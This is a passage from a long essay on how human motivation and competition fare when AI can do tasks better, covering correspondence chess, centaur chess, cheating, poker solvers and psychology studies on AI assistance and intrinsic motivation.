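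However, the desire for self-improvement may not carry over well to a post-instrumental world. A chess player today can get a perfect answer from an engine, but can become a better player only by practising. The device that writes knowledge into the retired engineer's brain might remove that need too. Chess players' enthusiasm has survived the loss of their place as the best source of moves, but this is weak evidence of how people would feel if skill no longer required effort either.

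Community is another reason to play, though engines have done it some damage. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, written by someone who played tournament chess in the 1990s and 2000s, describes the arguments after the games as the best part. The two players debated what should have happened while a crowd gathered, and anyone could offer an opinion, however weak a player they were. An engine can settle such an argument in seconds. People can still agree to leave it off, but they now have to choose to talk when they could just look up the answer. A contributor to the discussion of Go similarly complains that reviewing a game with an engine feels hollow because it is so strong and so unable to talk about what it is doing.

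Rivalry between equals accounts for the widest range of behaviour. It explains why Tinsley stopped playing for lack of competition, why chess players with well-matched opponents carry on although a machine could beat them all, and why Shin's match had a handicap. Some rivalries are between countries. In the Nongshim Cup, China, Japan and South Korea each enter five Go players, and the winner of each game stays on to face the next opponent. In *If even I lose, it's over*, Kim Ri-won (2026) recalls how close South Korea came to elimination in 2024, with Shin as its last hope. KataGo could have beaten all fifteen entrants, but that did not affect which country would win.

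It is less clear whether the rival has to be human. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, found that playing Stockfish was "nothing like playing a human", so he built a program that imitates ordinary players on Lichess. It aims to match a person's strength at any rating, predicts how long they would think about a move, and makes human-like mistakes when short of time. He built it for his own chess-training business, so he has an interest in its success. But if players mainly want a well-matched opponent who makes human mistakes, machines can increasingly provide one and could replace human rivals.

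Some players would object to playing a machine even if they couldn't tell it from a person. When people discover that an online opponent secretly used an engine, they feel cheated. A contributor to the Go discussion explains that anyone who wanted to play an AI could have done so, and this player had chosen a person. This suggests that many players care about who is making the moves as well as how good the game is. But they are partly objecting to the lie, so they might still be satisfied with an opponent they knew was an AI.

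## What happens to a game when players may use the machine?

Someone who secretly uses an engine online breaks a rule that almost all human chess depends on. Correspondence chess shows what happens without that rule. Opponents send their moves by post or, nowadays, through a web server. They may have 50 days for every ten moves, so a tournament can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and its latest rules require every rated event to allow them (ICCF, 2026).

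### Correspondence chess

Before strong engines, the best correspondence players won often. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner took the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Wins have since almost disappeared at the top. Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, found that draws made up 82.3 per cent of 1,512 games in finals and qualifying events that began between 2010 and 2013. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many tournaments.

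| World championship final | Began | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 110 of 135 games |
| 27th | 2011 | 120 of 136 |
| 28th | 2013 | 109 of 121 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 119 of 136 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 of 136 |
| 34th | 2024 | Every game finished by August 2026 |

The figures for the 26th and 28th finals leave out games that were still in progress when Nickel counted.

The few wins in recent finals had little to do with better chess. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. The other players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. Jon Edwards became champion with two wins, one of them because of a clerical error.

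All ten wins in the 33rd final came by forfeit, because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the event with ten games unfinished (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). His opponents in those games shared the title, and the six players who had already drawn with him finished half a point behind.

A contest can have many draws without being empty. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world title matches had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). But people make mistakes in drawn games too. Shahade's *Cognitive Ecstasy* (2026) describes the tenth game of the 2026 title match, in which Gukesh overlooked a winning pawn move that viewers could see on their screens, then nearly lost before drawing. A correspondence player has an engine to catch such mistakes, which leaves the opponent with almost nothing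 to exploit.

Edwards thinks that until recently people could still contribute. He used to win by out-researching his opponents and finding opening moves that the engines of the time misjudged. Newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, have removed most of those chances. He thinks the main hope left is slow plans whose purpose lies too far ahead for an engine to detect. In one game of the 32nd final, he spent 38 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn one square. "Such is the joy of high-level correspondence chess," he wrote in a comment quoted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves, so his enjoyment didn't depend on winning.

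A reader commenting on Nickel's article takes a harsher view: the computers are playing each other, and engine tournaments already do that without people.

Some people evidently still find it worthwhile. Correspondence chess appeals to "no more than a few thousand worldwide" (Lockwood, 2025, *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*), but players are not leaving in large numbers. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records 221 entrants to the world championship preliminaries, up from 180 the year before. The separate tournaments in which players qualify for titles attracted 1,000 players in 2025, down from 1,086. The federation has more trouble with the world championship final itself. It found only 15 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, instead of the usual 17, and has postponed the next one to 2027.

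These figures can't show how many people left when engines came into use, and those who remain may be the ones who mind engines least. Weaker players may also experience the game differently. A contributor to *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021) found no upward trend in draws among players rated below about 1800, even though the draw rate among the strongest players had passed 95 per cent. Another contributor suggested that many weaker players don't use engines.

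Organisers have tried to distinguish between draws and to make them less common. A tournament that began in November 2025 awards five points for a win and four points in total for a draw, with three going to the player who finishes with more material, if either does. Critics fear that players will stop sacrificing pieces. Another event starts from unbalanced openings, and a participant quoted in *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) was pleased that most games would not be draws. If an opening is too unbalanced, though, the winner may be whoever got the better side.

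The obvious alternative is to ban engines again, at least in a separate division. That idea failed to win a majority on the ICCF's rules committee, according to *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025). Doren gives no reason, but such a ban would be very hard to enforce against people who play from home for months.

### When a person and an engine were better together

Correspondence players were once harder to replace. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a single player consults an engine during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he writes that the idea was to create the highest level of chess ever played. His first opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers they tied 3–3, because Topalov's engine cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

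*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes a separate format, freestyle, that let teams combine any number of people and engines. Players called such a human–machine team a "centaur". Two American amateurs with three computers won the first big event in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines. Hardware mattered too. A team running Hydra, a powerful multiprocessor chess machine, won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

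It is less clear how much the people added. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the eight freestyle events of 2005–2008 with games that computers of the same period played alone, using a later engine to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's top-ranked moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Any advantage the teams had was small even then.

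Nobody can date the end of centaur chess precisely, partly because the main tournament series stopped in 2008. In an interview published by chess24 (2017), Kasparov said he still believed that a good operator with several programs could beat the best program alone. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that engines had for years been too strong to benefit from human help. A program had taken over the human's job of choosing between engines when they disagreed.

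*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) simulated how that job disappears. It paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. When the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 per cent against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35 per cent. A team managed by a strong chess engine scored up to 50 per cent, and one managed by a program trained only to recognise which partner to trust scored 54 per cent. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither team did better than Leela alone.

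Yet a manager that could look ahead at how the game would continue still benefited considerably from Maia. No manager without that foresight could tell when the weaker partner's moves would help. Maia only imitates an amateur's quick choices, so this result may understate what someone like Edwards could find in a week of study. But it suggests that a person can occasionally improve on the machine and still do best by always deferring to it.

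### What it takes to keep engines out

Ordinary chess avoids this outcome by banning engines during play, and the ban is hardest to enforce online. Sites compare a player's moves with an engine's and estimate how likely a person would be to find them. Kasparov, quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), wonders whether these detection programs are any less "intelligent" than the ones they detect. Detection is difficult because strong players often find the engine's move on their own, and a cheat who consults an engine only once or twice in a game leaves little evidence.

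Cheating happens in person too. In 2019 the chess grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught in a toilet with a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the international federation, FIDE, banned him for six years. Go has had cheating cases as well. In 2020 South Korea's Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game.

Suspicion of cheating can do damage even without proof. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, an American teenager. The organisers responded with stricter searches and a 15-minute delay to the broadcast. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but found no conclusive evidence of cheating in person.

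Much of what chess spends on enforcing fair play is people's time, though no overall figure seems to exist. Even the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which allows engines, has to check who is playing. Doren spent about two months investigating an allegation that one ICCF account was fraudulent. He confirmed it and uncovered five more fake accounts, but found the accuser's evidence worthless.

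### Poker after solvers

In poker, studying with a machine is separate from playing with one. Players can't see each other's cards, so playing well depends partly on being unpredictable. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100 on the last round, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one in three of these bets is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, so it gains nothing on average. In general, for a pot *P* and a bet *b*, the right share of bluffs is *b* / (*P* + 2*b*).

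A solver extends this reasoning to whole hands. It plays against itself repeatedly, shifting towards choices that would have done better, until neither side can gain much by changing strategy. Players have been able to buy solvers since about 2015. Professionals now study how often a solver bets, calls or bluffs in thousands of situations, much as Go players study engine openings.

Solvers have not driven people away from poker. The main event of the World Series of Poker attracted a record 10,112 entries in 2024. Nobody can memorise a solver's full strategy, and players still have to recognise the situation, remember roughly what to do and spot opponents' mistakes. As in checkers, a strategy designed to be safe doesn't necessarily take full advantage of a weak opponent.

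Online sites ban solvers during play because a player who could look up each decision would steadily take money from those who had to think. In 2020 the site GGPoker closed 40 accounts for using solvers this way and confiscated about $1.2 million. In a casino, it is harder to decide what counts as help during play. The winner of the 2024 main event consulted friends with a laptop between hands, and other players complained that this was too close to live assistance.

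### Shuffled starting positions

Even when live help is banned, players can memorise an engine's analysis before the game. Carlsen gave up defending his classical world title, and Big Think attributes his frustration with title matches to this kind of preparation. One remedy is to shuffle the pieces behind the pawns. The two bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, which allows 16 arrangements. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the knights on any two of the last five, which allows 10 placements. The king must stand between the rooks, so their positions are then fixed. That makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, so the game is often called Chess960. It is also called Freestyle chess, a name that used to refer to centaur chess.

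FIDE had held world championships in this form as Fischer Random before it recognised one as Freestyle chess in 2026. Carlsen won that event, beating Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final. He won the decisive third game from a lost position, according to FIDE (2026). Players who can't rely on preparation have to think from the first move, and they make mistakes early.

Shuffling the starting position works because human memory is limited, as did drawing checkers openings by lot. It helps much less when players can use an engine during the game, since the engine can calculate from any starting position. The ICCF has nevertheless created its own Chess960 world championship. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that the organisers of that correspondence final, which finished in June 2026, needed an extra tie-break, and that players who let their time run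 out distorted the results.

### Does every contest have to exclude the machine?

Cycling and sailing show that a contest can depend on a machine, although the other games here suggest that it needs an enforceable rule against one. A bicycle is a machine for going faster than a person can run, and cycling would not exist without it. The sport does forbid motors. Officials scan bicycles for hidden ones, and in 2016 they found one at the cyclo-cross world championships.

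Sailing allows much more automation. In the Vendée Globe, a solo race around the world, autopilots steer the boats most of the time. Sailors may plan their routes with software on board but may not get personalised routing advice from shore. Forty people started the 2024 race, more than ever before. They slept very little and still had to change sails, repair damage and decide how much risk to take.

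A contest can allow a machine as long as differences between the competitors still show in the result. A bicycle widens a stronger rider's lead. A chess engine gives weak and strong correspondence players nearly the same moves, so the result no longer shows their difference in skill. A tool can meet this condition at first and fail it later, as engines did in centaur chess. If autopilots and robots could one day handle everything on board, ocean racing would need a stricter rule too.

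Enforcement also depends on how easily officials can spot the forbidden machine. Kasparov dismisses the comparison between chess and footraces, which survived the car, because engines help people play better chess while cars don't help them run faster. A simpler difference is that a chess player can hide a phone in a pocket, while a runner has no way to use a car unnoticed.

### Who would enforce the rule elsewhere?

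Chess federations can search players, annul results and ban cheats. Few other parts of life have similar enforcement, but some restrictions are still possible. A school can hold supervised exams, and a craft guild could refuse its label to machine-made furniture. A group of friends can agree to cook without an AI's advice and stop inviting anyone who cheats. All these arrangements need people who want the same restriction and can exclude those who break it.

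Practical work differs from games because other people want the result. A company that refused to use AI would lose customers to one that used it, unless the customers valued human work for its own sake. A government could remove that competition by banning AI from medical diagnosis, for example, but patients would then get worse diagnoses. Nobody suffers comparable harm when a chess tournament bans AI, even if the moves are worse. Banning AI can therefore protect a contest, but it is a poor way to make people needed again, because it would create the need by withholding help.

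The retired engineer could also make it a rule to learn mathematics without the device that writes it into her brain. No official would check, so the rule would hold only as long as she resisted using the device when the work became tedious.

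## What makes people do things for their own sake, and does AI help weaken it?

The engineer will find her rule easier to keep if she enjoys doing mathematics. Chess players still enjoy chess even though engines play it better, but they switch the engine off before a game. In most other activities, people now have AI at hand while they work, so it matters whether using it makes them less interested in the work.

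### Three psychological needs

Much of the research on this question relies on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s. They hold that people tend to find an activity interesting for its own sake when it satisfies three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the experience of acting willingly), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). People can get help and still act autonomously. A student who is glad to ask a friend for advice is acting autonomously, unlike one who works alone because the teacher insists. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to jobs.

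Researchers usually measure these needs by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" for autonomy, "I feel confident that I can do things well" for competence, and "I feel that the people I care about also care about me" for relatedness. To measure intrinsic motivation, they can ask people how much they enjoyed a task, or leave them alone and see whether they carry on with it. Watching people is more convincing, but *Generative AI and student motivation* (Pan, Abuhassna and Jiang, 2026), a review of 39 studies, found that questionnaires dominate the research on AI.

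On this theory, help can strengthen or weaken motivation. Suppose the engineer gets stuck on a proof and asks an AI for a hint. If she then finishes the proof, she has evidence that she can do mathematics, and she has kept control of the work by choosing when to ask. If the AI shows her the whole proof, she learns nothing about her own ability. If it corrects each line before she has finished writing it, she also loses control of the work. The help can affect relatedness too, since she might discuss the hint with a friend or stop calling the friend who used to give her hints.

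The theory also covers people who act willingly without enjoying what they do. A nurse may find changing dressings dull but do it gladly because she wants her patients to heal. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which this kind of motivation best predicted how well people performed, while intrinsic motivation best predicted their well-being. In a post-instrumental world, the nurse would lose her reason because her patients would heal without her. People there would have to rely much more on intrinsic motivation, so it would be bad if AI help weakened that too.

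### What payment does to interest

Psychologists were studying how outside influences affect interest long before AI, starting with money. In an experiment Deci published in 1971, 24 students came to three sessions to work on the Soma cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces fit into many shapes. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing, while someone timed them through a one-way window.

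In the second session, half of the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third session nobody was paid, and these students spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the puzzle than in the first. The students who were never paid spent about 28 seconds more. With only twelve people in each group, chance could have produced the difference, but other researchers later found similar effects. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing. Those who drew to win a certificate later spent about half as much time drawing as the others, including those who received the same certificate as a surprise.

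Rewards can make people less willing to do an activity for its own sake, which psychologists call the *undermining effect*. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan explain it as a loss of autonomy, because people who expect a reward come to feel that it controls what they do. Praise can have the opposite effect because people learn from it that they are good at something. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments by Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner, expected rewards such as money or prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn the rewards. Praise increased that time by about as much. Rewards had much less effect on how interested people said they were.

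The meta-analysis was partly a reply to Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had combined about a hundred experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards did harm only in narrow circumstances that teachers and employers could easily avoid. Deci and his colleagues objected that this analysis mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had little interest to lose. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analyzed the two kinds of task separately. They found that rewards made dull tasks more appealing, and that rewards for interesting tasks did harm mainly when they depended little on how well people performed.

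Both camps accepted that paying people simply for doing something they already enjoy can make them less likely to do it later, but they disagreed about how often this happens outside the laboratory.

AI help is not a reward, so these results don't carry over directly. They are even partly encouraging for a post-instrumental world, where money couldn't weaken people's interest in mathematics because nobody would do it for money. But they also suggest that an outside influence can change how people feel about an activity even after the influence is gone. Several experiments on AI have a similar design, in which people get help and then lose it.

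### Taking the help away

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 3,500 people wrote things like a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and did the next alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). People produced better work with ChatGPT, but when they did the next task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

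The researchers think that people felt less connected to the task because they were not fully in charge of the result, which would be a loss of autonomy. But writing an email without AI may also have felt tedious because the previous task had been quick. If this contrast is the whole explanation, any easy task beforehand would have had the same effect, and it might fade once people got used to writing again.

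Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured what people did rather than how they said they felt. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group was given three more problems to do alone. A control group did all 15 without AI. Everyone could skip a problem by pressing a button, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a decision not to try.

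People who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the last three problems and solved 57 per cent, while the control group skipped 11 per cent and solved 74 per cent. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass that test using its answers, so their group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The AI group lost only six of its 191 people, while the control group lost 43 of 163.

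The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and took that away too. The AI group still solved fewer of the final problems, 71 per cent against 77 per cent. It also skipped more of them, 10 per cent against 7 per cent, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The loss of persistence was greatest among people who had asked the AI for answers. They made up 61 per cent of the AI group and skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations skipped 5 per cent. This fits self-determination theory, since a hint leaves people something to accomplish. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less keen from the start. The groups had looked alike on the easy problems beforehand, but almost nobody skipped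 those, so they were a poor test of who would persist when the work got harder.

A third experiment used reading comprehension and again tested people first. Those who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that AI help made people give up sooner, though it had only 168 participants.

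Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes how long people expect a task to take, so ordinary thinking starts to feel slow. People who get answers also miss the practice that would have shown them what they can do. Either could reduce persistence, but persistence isn't the same as interest. Someone doing fractions for $2.60 may never have enjoyed them, and so may have had no intrinsic motivation to lose.

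### Who does the interesting part?

The difference between hints and answers suggests that motivation depends on which part of the work people leave to the AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this by dividing up the work themselves. In their study, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, wrote one with ChatGPT. They worked in one of three ways, chosen at random:

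- **Approving.** The AI came up with the idea, outlined the story, drafted it and edited it. The student could accept or reject its work but could not contribute ideas.
- **Planning.** The student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- **Sharing.** The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

Students who only approved the AI's work were the least satisfied. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". On a seven-point scale, their rating of how much freedom the process gave them fell from 5.10 when they wrote alone to 4.31 with AI. In essays afterwards, they expressed less pride in their stories than the other students. The planners and sharers expressed similar amounts of pride, so whether students have real control may matter more than when they have it. But Hosanagar and Ahn found no statistically significant differences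 between the groups in how much their ratings of the process had changed since the first day.

The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022 that is far weaker than today's. Some students complained that its stories were "generic" and "flat", so they may have disliked the stories as much as their own small part in producing them. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because they think people want to use their judgement and feel that the work is theirs. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it. If the stories were brilliant, students might enjoy approving them more, or they might feel even less necessary.

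Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a study in which about 270 professionals did a writing task by hand, used AI to develop their own ideas, or copied and pasted what the AI wrote. Those who copied felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership of the work than those who wrote by hand, and found it nearly 10 per cent less meaningful. Those who developed their own ideas with AI felt much the same as those who wrote by hand.

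Yet the copiers rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29 per cent higher than people writing by hand did. When everyone then did another task without AI, the copiers' satisfaction with the result fell to 21 per cent below that of people who had written by hand both times. The copiers also still found the work less meaningful. Researchers who measured only enjoyment, and only while people had the AI, would have concluded that it was good for motivation.

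The conference poster *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of meaning. In its study of 408 participants, using AI for a task made people feel that the task was less meaningful and less their own. The effect was weaker in people who were satisfied with their jobs.

Because it matters who does the interesting part of a job, it also matters which parts AI can do. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They used patents to estimate which tasks were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could take them over or greatly speed them up. The exposed tasks, such as an art director's first layouts, scored higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do them. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling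 students, involved more personal contact and relationships.

In terms of self-determination theory, AI seems to be reaching work that satisfies autonomy sooner than work that satisfies relatedness, though the differences were mostly small. Tasks exposed to AI also seemed more creative, but that finding disappeared when Ranjit and colleagues used only the ratings from people. The study can't show how much enjoyment people have lost, because it measures what AI could do to enjoyable work, and a designer whose software can produce a first layout may still choose to draw one.

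### Why many studies find higher motivation

Many studies find that AI makes students more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 controlled studies with a total of 6,059 participants. On average, motivation was 0.764 standard deviations higher with AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI was more motivated than about 78 per cent of those without it. But the results varied widely, and Fang and colleagues attribute about 94 per cent of the variation to real differences between the studies.

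One such difference is what students use the AI for. Getting feedback on their own work was the most common activity, featuring in 17 of the 39 studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed. Comments on something a student has already written can help her feel more competent, an opportunity she doesn't get from copying an answer. But Pan and colleagues warn that an activity that could satisfy a need doesn't always do so.

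Shao and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, found one of the larger gains. They gave 200 science and engineering students a short academic writing task. Half could consult the AI model DeepSeek, and the other half had only academic databases and a writing guide. The students with DeepSeek averaged 5.78 on a seven-point scale of interest and enjoyment, and the others averaged 4.07. The researchers had encouraged the DeepSeek group to revise their work repeatedly and not simply accept the AI's text. The students were not divided into groups fully at random, and they knew who had the AI.

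The students also filled in the questionnaire as soon as they had finished, and Shao and Wang did not ask them to write anything without DeepSeek afterwards. The professionals in the Penn State study were happiest at that point, even those who had only copied. If Shao and Wang had set another task without AI, they might also have found a drop, though their students had used AI more actively.

Survey results are also positive, but they are harder to interpret. Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 915 students in the humanities and social sciences for *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*. Of these, 65 per cent said AI had increased their motivation to learn, 22 per cent noticed almost no change and 13 per cent reported a decline. About 96 per cent said AI made them more efficient, and a student who finishes her coursework faster may well feel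 more motivated without finding the subject any more interesting. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 360 employees in three waves and found that those who used AI more felt better at work, apparently because they found their work more meaningful and engaging. But enthusiastic employees may also be quicker to take up AI.

So the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. People often enjoy a task more when AI makes it easier, then enjoy the next one less if they have to do it without AI. They also seem to lose less motivation when AI comments on their work than when it does the work for them. These patterns don't explain every difference between studies. Fang and colleagues cite a ten-week study in which students learning English with ChatGPT reported lower motivation than classmates without it, and a seven-month study in which AI helped students stay enthusiastic. Some early gains may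 come from the tool's novelty, but nobody yet knows whether motivation usually rises or falls after years of use.

### When AI could do the work but hasn't

In the experiments, researchers decided when people could use AI, but the engineer would have to decide for herself each time, as students already do. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students on a compulsory programming course whose assignments an AI could complete in moments.

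Several of the 13 students had loved struggling with problems, and one was most excited when an answer came to him in a dream. But eight of the 13 felt less sense of accomplishment when they used AI, and some were discouraged just by knowing what it could do. A student who found coding exciting said it was "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something an AI could do in three seconds. Others were put off by their classmates' use of AI. One said he would be more inclined to use AI if he thought 90 per cent of the class was doing so, which suggests that a personal rule against using it is harder to keep when everyone else uses it.

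Twelve of the 13 students valued learning through effort and also felt tempted to avoid it. Seven mostly resisted by setting themselves limits, such as using AI only to check finished work, or by reminding themselves that they were there to learn. One of them had no objection to AI writing code but added, "I want to code too!" He cared about doing the work himself and not only about having a program that ran, which directly answers premise 1 of the redundancy argument. Five other students also valued effort, but that was not enough to stop them from using AI in ways they thought were bad for their learning.

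Some students, though, enjoyed programming more with AI because it relieved the frustration of being stuck. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers showed everyone a one-minute video of AI writing code before asking how AI affected them, which may have brought their worries to mind.

An experiment with a simpler task suggests that merely believing AI has done some work can put people off slightly. In the experiment, described in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, people saw slogans labelled as the work of either humans or AI. Those who saw the AI label found the task less meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small difference. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan of their own, a relative drop of about 13 per cent, since only about a quarter of participants contributed one.

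### From fractions to a life without need

All this evidence comes from people whose lives are very different from the one the engineer would have. Most of the experiments were short. Those by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off by the evening. Or it might build up over years, if each shortcut makes the next piece of unaided work feel harder.

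People in the experiments did tasks that someone else had chosen, usually for money or course credit. A person who has loved mathematics since childhood may react differently from someone who agreed to do fractions for an experiment. One of the programming students did his coursework only for the grade but wrote computer games for fun, and he said AI had made those projects more enjoyable.

Most of these people also expected to need their skills later. That expectation can keep people going, as it did for one student who didn't enjoy programming but wanted to be able to do it unaided once he graduated. Thinking about the future can also discourage them, and several of his classmates worried that AI would make programming skills less valuable. A post-instrumental world would remove both this reason to persist and the fear of wasting time on a skill that no employer wants.

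An experiment based on Deci's puzzle room could come closer to a world where AI can solve every challenge. Researchers could leave people alone with a puzzle, some magazines and an AI that would solve the puzzle on request, with no pay or grade at stake. They could time how long people chose to work on the puzzle themselves, then invite them back over several months to see whether they still did.

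## Does difficulty make an activity worth more?

Much of the research on effort suggests that people given a puzzle and an AI would ask the AI to solve it. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work, and people will accept a smaller reward to avoid hard thinking. Yet people also climb mountains, run marathons and do Sudoku in their spare time. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews the evidence that people avoid effort and also value some things more because they took effort.

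If effort adds value, the retired engineer has a reason to learn mathematics slowly even though a device could give her the knowledge instantly. But the added value might be an illusion or depend on conditions that AI would remove.

Difficulty is a property of a task, while effort is how hard someone works at it. People usually put more effort into harder tasks, until the tasks become so hard that they give up.

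### What people choose

Mental effort is unpleasant even for volunteers, according to Radboud University's *Thinking hard ‘hurts’*, which describes a study of people from different countries and professions. It concludes that "we mainly do Sudoku puzzles because of the reward", not because we enjoy the thinking. But the reward for a Sudoku is usually the satisfaction of having solved it, and few people get that from copying the answer.

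Extra effort can also spoil a game. Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, had 36 students shoot aliens with weapons they charged by tapping a key. Some weapons needed 11 to 20 taps and others 21 to 30. On a seven-point scale, the students' liking for the easy weapons rose from 4.08 before the game to 5.32 afterwards, while their liking for the hard ones fell from 4.67 to 2.82. They succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with both. The extra taps made the game more tiring but gave the students nothing to work out, so the result is evidence against the value of effort itself more than the value of challenge.

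In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them no extra money. Participants said they found the task interesting, didn't want to sit and wait, or didn't want to get out of practice. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* suggests another explanation, that the harder task may not be much harder for the people who choose it. Most participants in its experiments strongly preferred the easy task.

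### Why effort might add value

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, including *effort justification*, in which people who have worked hard for something persuade themselves that it was worth the work. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than women who had a mild initiation or none. The effect is weaker when people have another explanation for their effort, such as good pay.

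Rats, pigeons, starlings and even locusts also value food more after working for it, which justification can't easily explain. A simpler mechanism is *contrast*. Effort leaves an animal tired and hungry, so the food that follows is a bigger improvement.

A third possibility is *learned industriousness*. Hard work often brings better rewards, so effort itself can come to feel rewarding. After being rewarded for pressing a lever hard, rats persist longer at running down a runway, and children rewarded for demanding tasks try harder at unrelated ones. The evidence in adults is less consistent. In 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues found only limited evidence that people rewarded for choosing hard tasks kept choosing them after the rewards stopped.

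Effort can also be a sign of competence, which self-determination theory treats as a basic need. Besides the table itself, a person who builds a table gets some evidence that they can build things.

AI would weaken some of these mechanisms more than others. People could still justify their efforts afterward, and a meal would still taste better after a long walk. Learned industriousness is more vulnerable, because a child who gets everything by asking an AI has little chance to learn that effort brings rewards.

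Inzlicht and colleagues also describe the value of effort with a simple model. Suppose someone makes an effort *e* and obtains an outcome worth *V*. The effort may add a bonus to the outcome, *w* × *e* × *V*, where *w* is how much the person's effort affects the value of what they get. It may also bring a reward of its own, *R*(*e*), and it has a cost, *C*(*e*). If an AI would deliver the same outcome anyway, the person gets *V* without trying, and effort is worthwhile only if

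*w* × *e* × *V* + *R*(*e*) > *C*(*e*).

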